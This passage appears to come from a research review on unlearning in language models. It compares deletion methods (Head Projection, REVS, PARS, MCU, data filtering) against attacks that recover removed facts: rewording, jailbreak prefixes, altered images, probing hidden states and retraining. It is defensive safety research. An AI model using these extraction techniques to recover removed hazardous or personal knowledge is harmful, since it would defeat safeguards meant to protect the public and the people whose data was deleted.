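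An attacker can now reword the question, alter the image, or do both. The hardest altered images were new pictures, which an image generator made from a description of the original. The hardest questions began with a jailbreak prompt, text meant to get a model past its safeguards. These are the success rates, in percent, for a budget of 20:

| Objective | Head Projection attack | Probability Delta attack | Head Projection attack after further finetuning | Image and question both changed |
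|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Response | 77.7 | 93.0 | 81.7 | 78.9 |
| Fact Erasure | 30.0 | 29.6 | 41.2 | 45.5 |
| Error Injection | 42.3 | 47.7 | 46.8 | 48.5 |
| Head Projection | 3.6 | 13.3 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| Max-Entropy | 18.5 | 18.1 | 25.3 | 43.1 |
| Fact Erasure with paraphrases | 15.9 | 19.5 | 22.9 | 32.2 |

This time the Head Projection objective did best against every attack. It also helped against rewording, which neither whitebox objective had done for GPT-J. The combined image-and-text attack succeeded 15.7 percent of the time, compared with 45.5 percent under Fact Erasure. Tuning may partly explain the change in ranking. The researchers adjusted each objective until its rewrite score was reasonable, but Head Projection reached 99.9 percent and Max-Entropy only 88.3, so Max-Entropy may have lost partly because its edits were weaker. They noted that Head Projection was more sensitive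 to its settings, which makes it harder for others to rely on.

The 3.6 percent figure is for the attack that the objective directly opposes. An attacker who switched to Probability Delta would recover 13.3 percent. Further finetuning on random, unrelated data raised the Head Projection attack's success from 3.6 to 12.1 percent, even though that data did not teach the model the deleted answers. Elsewhere the paper gives 5.2 percent for what appears to be the same test, so the size of this rebound is uncertain. Fact Erasure also showed a rebound, from 30.0 to 41.2 percent.

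Paraphrases helped in this study. Training on easy rewordings, which only put an irrelevant phrase before the question, also protected against the jailbreak prompts. Together with the finetuning result on GPT-J, this suggests that whether paraphrases help may depend more on the editing method than on whether the model handles images. Training on altered images was less useful because it protected only against attacks with images of the same kind.

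The location of the edit also mattered. When the researchers applied the Head Projection objective to the component that passes image information to the language model, instead of a layer of the language model itself, the combined attack succeeded 57.3 percent of the time.

The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 resisted the attacks better than the 7-billion-parameter version. The researchers suggest that larger models may be easier to protect, but the evidence for a trend is weak because they compared only two sizes of one model under one objective, Fact Erasure.

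### REVS and real personal data

All of these experiments used harmless facts instead of sensitive ones. In *REVS*, Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) tested deletion on personal data that models had actually memorized. They found 205 email addresses and 203 web addresses that Llama-3-8B could reproduce exactly when given the text that preceded them, and 288 email addresses that GPT-J could. They also finetuned both models to memorize invented US social security numbers.

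REVS lowers the rank of a token directly, without gradient descent. Each column of an MLP's second matrix is a vector that the layer adds to the hidden state, with a strength that depends on the prompt. Ashuach and colleagues call these columns neurons.

1. Apply the logit lens to each layer's MLP output and select the layers where the token ranks high.
2. In each of those layers, take the neurons that the prompt activates most strongly, and pick from them the ones that most favor the token.
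3. Convert a chosen neuron into scores over the vocabulary, replace the token's score with a very low one, and convert the result back into a neuron. The conversion back is only approximate, so REVS checks the token's new rank and adjusts the score until the rank is low enough. For GPT-J, the target was a rank of about 37,500 out of 50,400.
4. Repeat with further neurons until the token ranks low in the layer's output or the number of edited neurons reaches a limit, which was 30 per layer in GPT-J.

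An email address takes several tokens, and REVS deletes only the two rarest. In "lewis.david@email.com", these are "wis" and "avid". The rationale is that an attacker needs the whole address, so deleting part of it is enough. This is less convincing when the prompt is "Contact David Lewis at", because a person could guess both missing tokens from the name.

Ashuach and colleagues compared REVS with Head Projection and Max-Entropy, among other methods. Their resistance score combines three attacks, each of which takes the top 100 tokens at every layer as candidates. A score of 100 means that at least one of the two deleted tokens never appeared among the candidates. The second figure in each cell is the percentage of other memorized items that the model could still reproduce, so higher is better.

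| Model and data | REVS | Head Projection | Max-Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, emails | 72.0 / 65.7 | 70.3 / 20.4 | 72.8 / 20.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, web addresses | 82.8 / 30.9 | 37.8 / 7.3 | 44.9 / 8.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, social security numbers | 99.3 / 82.2 | 8.6 / 4.2 | 13.6 / 1.4 |
| GPT-J, emails | 83.5 / 69.0 | 79.9 / 75.6 | 54.8 / 57.9 |
| GPT-J, social security numbers | 99.1 / 70.3 | 84.6 / 29.3 | 43.7 / 27.7 |

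REVS usually did better than the two older methods, often by a wide margin. For emails in Llama-3-8B, all three methods resisted the attacks about equally well, but the two older ones erased roughly four-fifths of the addresses the model was supposed to keep. For emails in GPT-J, Head Projection came close to REVS on resistance and preserved more of the other addresses.

The comparison tested the older objectives under harder conditions than the original study had. Patil and colleagues deleted one fact at a time, whereas Ashuach and colleagues deleted 50 email or web addresses, or 20 social security numbers, before testing. They also edited several layers at once, which was the kind of edit where the objectives had done worst on GPT-J. But someone who has to remove many people's details would face similar conditions, so the results are still a fair warning about using these objectives in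 practice.

It is less clear how well REVS would resist a different kind of attack. All three attacks use the logit lens to read token rankings, and REVS works by lowering those rankings. One of the attacks, a variant of Probability Delta, tested very little, since unedited models already scored between 84 and 97 against it. This may be because it used changes in raw scores rather than in probabilities. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that REVS still needs testing with probes (small models trained to detect information in hidden states) and on more data.

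Researchers have continued to develop deletion at intermediate layers. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue against targeting the same layer for every fact, because the layer where an answer forms varies widely between inputs. Their method uses the logit lens to find the earliest layer from which the answer stays ranked first, then trains the model so the hidden state there no longer points toward that answer. In a test on facts about invented authors, it usually matched a model that had never seen those facts more closely than five other unlearning methods did, though the five didn't include Head Projection or Max-Entropy.

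## Whether unlearning can serve as a safety tool

Patil, Hase and Bansal deleted harmless one-word facts, one at a time. Deleting personal data is most similar to this, because a phone number is also a specific answer to a specific question, and people ask for deletion case by case. Dangerous knowledge is much broader. To remove everything useful about biological weapons from a model, a developer would have to delete thousands of facts and techniques, and could not write a prompt for each one.

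Later researchers have therefore mostly used methods that train the model on a whole collection of unwanted text, the "forget set". Gradient difference makes this text less probable while keeping other text probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the unwanted text as an answer a rater rejected. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the hidden states for unwanted text toward a fixed random vector. Researchers often test such methods on dangerous knowledge using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for hazardous information.

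### What hidden states can keep

The 2023 attacks recovered deleted answers from the middle layers of edited models. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the final hidden state can contain information that the model's output doesn't reveal.

Their argument relies on the fact that softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between token scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give three tokens probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent, and so do scores of 7, 6 and 5. Suppose that moving the hidden state in some direction $v$ raises every token's score by the same amount. The secret could then determine how far the hidden state lies along $v$ without affecting the output, and someone who could read the hidden state could still work out the secret.

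The theorem gives a bound for each side. Let $S$ be the secret, $R$ the final hidden state, $Z$ the next token and $C$ the text so far. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

Here $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for a given secret, $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely these positions spread, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise around them. The number $\varepsilon$ measures how unevenly a step along $v$ changes the token scores. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output reveals nothing, but $\varepsilon$ does not appear in the first bound.

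This proves that a secret can be hidden in a model without being removed, but not that any particular unlearning method has this effect. It also exposes a possible gap in Max-Entropy and Head Projection. Both objectives use the logit lens to decode hidden states. The logit lens relies on the model's output matrix, so they would largely miss information stored along such a direction.

To look for hidden information, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output matrix for each layer instead of reusing the model's own. They trained these probes on 80 percent of the deleted questions and answers and tested them on the rest. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, almost every unlearning method left more information in the hidden states than in the output. Results were similar on MUSE-News, which uses BBC articles. A model unlearned with NPO gave 2004 as the year Paul O'Grady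 hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, while the probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

The WMDP result matters most for safety. The RMU model answered only 31 percent of the multiple-choice biology questions correctly, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. But when the probes had to generate free-form answers, they recovered more from the RMU model than from models unlearned with NPO. A low multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence of removal. However, Reisizadeh and colleagues did not run the probes on a model that had never seen the data, so some of the recovered answers may have been good guesses, as with the CounterFact facts.

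They also propose a remedy, PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression). It trains probes to read the unwanted text from several layers, then changes the model so that even the best probes fail, while protecting other knowledge. PARS resembles the 2023 objectives for intermediate layers, but it uses trainable probes instead of the fixed logit lens. The table shows how much of the unwanted knowledge appeared in the models' answers. Lower is better except in the last column. SAM is NPO with an addition meant to resist relearning.

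| Benchmark and method | Single answer | Over 64 sampled answers | After retraining on some of the data | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, no unlearning | 26.7 | 84.3 | – | 30.9 |
| TOFU, NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 20.4 | 29.6 |
| TOFU, PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 34.7 |
| MUSE-News, no unlearning | 63.7 | 96.4 | – | 55.2 |
| MUSE-News, NPO | 41.3 | 90.9 | 50.1 | 41.8 |
| MUSE-News, SAM | 42.3 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 42.6 |
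| MUSE-News, PARS | 40.1 | 80.6 | 45.3 | 41.7 |

PARS usually did best, but its gains are modest. Someone who could sample 64 answers would still see most of the unwanted knowledge on both benchmarks. The largest improvement was in limiting word-for-word reproduction of news articles after retraining, where PARS scored 26.8 and SAM scored 41.3. That is a 35 percent reduction, although the paper's text gives the figure as 61 percent. PARS has not been tested on WMDP, so its value against dangerous knowledge is unknown.

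Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, offer an audit that does include a control. They train two simple classifiers to recognize text from the forget set, one on the original model's hidden states and one on the unlearned model's, and require the two to agree. The information both classifiers can use is the "residual knowledge", which can be at most 1 bit. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent (training that only makes the forget set less probable), 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU. A model retrained without the forget set had 0.002.

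Residual knowledge also correlated with the success of two known attacks, at 0.45 to 0.71 across three model families, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a model has memorized a text. A high score can therefore serve as a warning, but the correlation is too weak for a low score to certify a model as safe. The audit rated RMU best, whereas Reisizadeh and colleagues found that it leaked heavily. Both findings can be right, because recognizing that a text belongs to the forget set is a different task from producing the answer.

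### Whether removed facts return

An attacker who has the weights can also retrain the model. Patil and colleagues saw a mild form of this in LLaVA, where finetuning on unrelated data restored some deleted answers. Retraining on the removed facts is harder to interpret, since a model that then answers correctly may have learned the facts again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way around this problem. They chose facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and unlearned all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Learning the date of one event doesn't help with another, so any facts that return must still have been in the weights. They report the result as a recovery rate:

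$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for all three methods tested, including gradient difference and RMU. The rate doesn't fall to zero even when a fact is gone, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. If the original model scores 70 percent, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 36 percent (25 divided by 70). Still, a rate of 88 percent means the leading methods of 2024 mostly hid knowledge without removing it.

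Deeb and Roger got a different result with invented birthdays, which they taught to a model by finetuning and then unlearned. At first the birthdays seemed to come back too, but some names were mistakenly listed twice in the dataset with different birthdays. After they corrected this error, the recovery rate was below 35 percent for two of the three unlearning methods, close to what guessing would give. The rate was still high for the third method, RMU.

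The correction suggests that facts added by finetuning are easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that finetuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. They tested only one finetuned dataset, so this remains tentative. The models in the TOFU and MUSE tests above had also learned the unwanted material by finetuning, so those tests may overstate how well unlearning works. The CounterFact experiments avoid this problem because GPT-J had learned the facts in pretraining.

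The test can also miss information that remains. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. A high recovery rate is therefore good evidence that information remains, but a low rate is only tentative evidence that it was removed.

Much more encouraging results came in 2026. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, first asked why relearning is so easy. A model's internal vectors vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along all the others. Existing methods mostly change the model along the dominant few, and retraining often reversed more than 90 percent of that change. In a simplified mathematical model of training, the share of the change that an attacker reverses along direction $k$ after $T$ steps is about

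$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), leaves the dominant directions out of the unlearning objective so that the changes fall mainly on the others.

They used Deeb and Roger's test with Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP biology and a general-knowledge test. MLP Breaking pushes the MLP outputs for unwanted text away from their original values. CIR, an earlier technique, filters dominant directions out of the weight updates.

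| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking and MCU | 29.1 | 57.5 | 60.3 |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

With all three techniques, accuracy after retraining was barely above guessing, and the model lost almost no general knowledge. CIR accounted for most of this effect, since MCU alone changed little. MCU contributed more on the cybersecurity questions, where adding it to CIR lowered accuracy after retraining from 37.2 to 31.6 percent.

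This is a large advance on results from 2024, but it was measured with multiple-choice questions, and the RMU probes showed how misleading those can be. Xiao and colleagues also leave jailbreaks for future work.

Two later papers support the same conclusion. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model unlearned with NPO answered 63 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly after retraining on 60 examples, but only 36 percent with added protection. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports another method that lowers recovery, although recovery still rises when the retraining data contains more of the removed material. Based on tests that retrained publicly available unlearned models, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) suggests that developers often test resistance to relearning too little, which makes outside checks important.

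### Harmful capability from harmless knowledge

Even a perfect method for removing facts might not remove a dangerous capability. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model could rebuild such a capability from the harmless knowledge it keeps. A capable model that has unlearned a particular software exploit, for example, might work it out again from basic programming concepts. Removing those concepts too would ruin the model for ordinary programming.

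They raise other difficulties. The same details of a security flaw help both the person who repairs it and the person who exploits it, so deleting them from the weights withholds them from both. A model that has lost its knowledge of a danger may also fail to recognize it in a user's request. And if each deletion slightly damages the model, a long series of them could damage it badly.

Most of this is argument rather than experiment. Barez and colleagues don't measure how often models rebuild a removed capability, and the WMDP scores can't show this either, because they come from separate questions and don't measure whether a model can carry out a dangerous project. The argument becomes stronger as models get better at reasoning. It is much weaker for personal data, since a model can't deduce a phone number it has never seen. Barez and colleagues accordingly call privacy and legal compliance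 the most viable use of unlearning.

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between suppressing an answer, weakening its trace in the hidden states, and "true forgetting", which would make the model equivalent to one retrained without the data. They consider suppression enough for copyrighted text and weakening the trace enough for personal data, but think hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, which none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves. Requiring true forgetting makes sense for open-weight models, but it is stricter than necessary for models that outsiders can only prompt.

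Unlearning can also change behavior unrelated to the target. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the random vector in an RMU-like method with one associated with truthfulness. The resulting models scored about as low on WMDP as models unlearned with a random vector, and they became more truthful on a separate test. Other vectors could shift sentiment, bias or the tendency to refuse, which the researchers describe as a possible hidden risk. A developer who unlearns dangerous knowledge this way should retest the model's other safety behavior.

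### Leaving the data out before training

Patil, Hase and Bansal preferred editing to filtering the training data, but they did not test whether editing was better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

Their filter starts with a list of key terms drawn from biology papers. The stricter version removes any document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version passes some flagged documents to a small classifier and keeps those it classifies as harmless. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

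The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times better than the methods that O'Brien and colleagues applied to finished models. The strongest of those methods was circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its hidden states for harmful text no longer resemble the original ones. O'Brien and colleagues did not test ROME or MEMIT. The newer MCU result comes from a much smaller retraining test, so it doesn't show that unlearning now matches filtering.

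This evidence makes filtering the training data preferable to editing when a developer wants to keep a whole dangerous subject out of a model it has yet to train. The cost of retraining hardly matters in that case, because the developer will pay for training anyway. That cost is still a reason to edit a model already in use or to delete one person's address. It is unclear how well the result carries over to stronger models. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model answered only about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and a more capable model might infer more of what the filter removed.

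Unlearning and filtering share a limit. The filtered models could use the missing information when it was in the prompt, for instance because a search tool had found it.

### One safeguard among several

Developers can use more than one method. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, describes a "defence-in-depth" strategy that combines safeguards during training, at deployment and afterwards. It also reports that in tests, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time, which is why one layer is not enough.

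Unlearning fits this strategy best when a developer keeps the weights private. Outsiders then can't read the hidden states, and they can't retrain the model unless the developer sells finetuning access. They can still extract some information by rewording questions and sampling many answers, but other safeguards can catch part of it. If, for example, a filter missed 10 percent of harmful requests and an unlearned model could still answer 30 percent of those, only 3 percent would succeed. The real figure would probably be higher, because a prompt that gets past the filter may also be better at drawing out what remains in the model.

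Goel and colleagues combined unlearning with refusal, using their audit to make an unlearned model decline questions that seemed to touch on knowledge left over after unlearning. With the RMU unlearning method on the TOFU benchmark, this raised a standard measure of forgetting from 0.72 to 0.83, while general usefulness fell only from 0.51 to 0.49. Anyone running the model on their own computer could switch this check off.

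Open-weight models are harder to safeguard. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 edition of the international report, says that technical safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations, and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when the weights are public. These judgments concern safeguards in general, not unlearning specifically, but O'Brien and colleagues' experiments support them. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped when dangerous information appeared in the prompt, which filtering alone couldn't handle. None of the defenses they tested, alone or together, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with the missing information.
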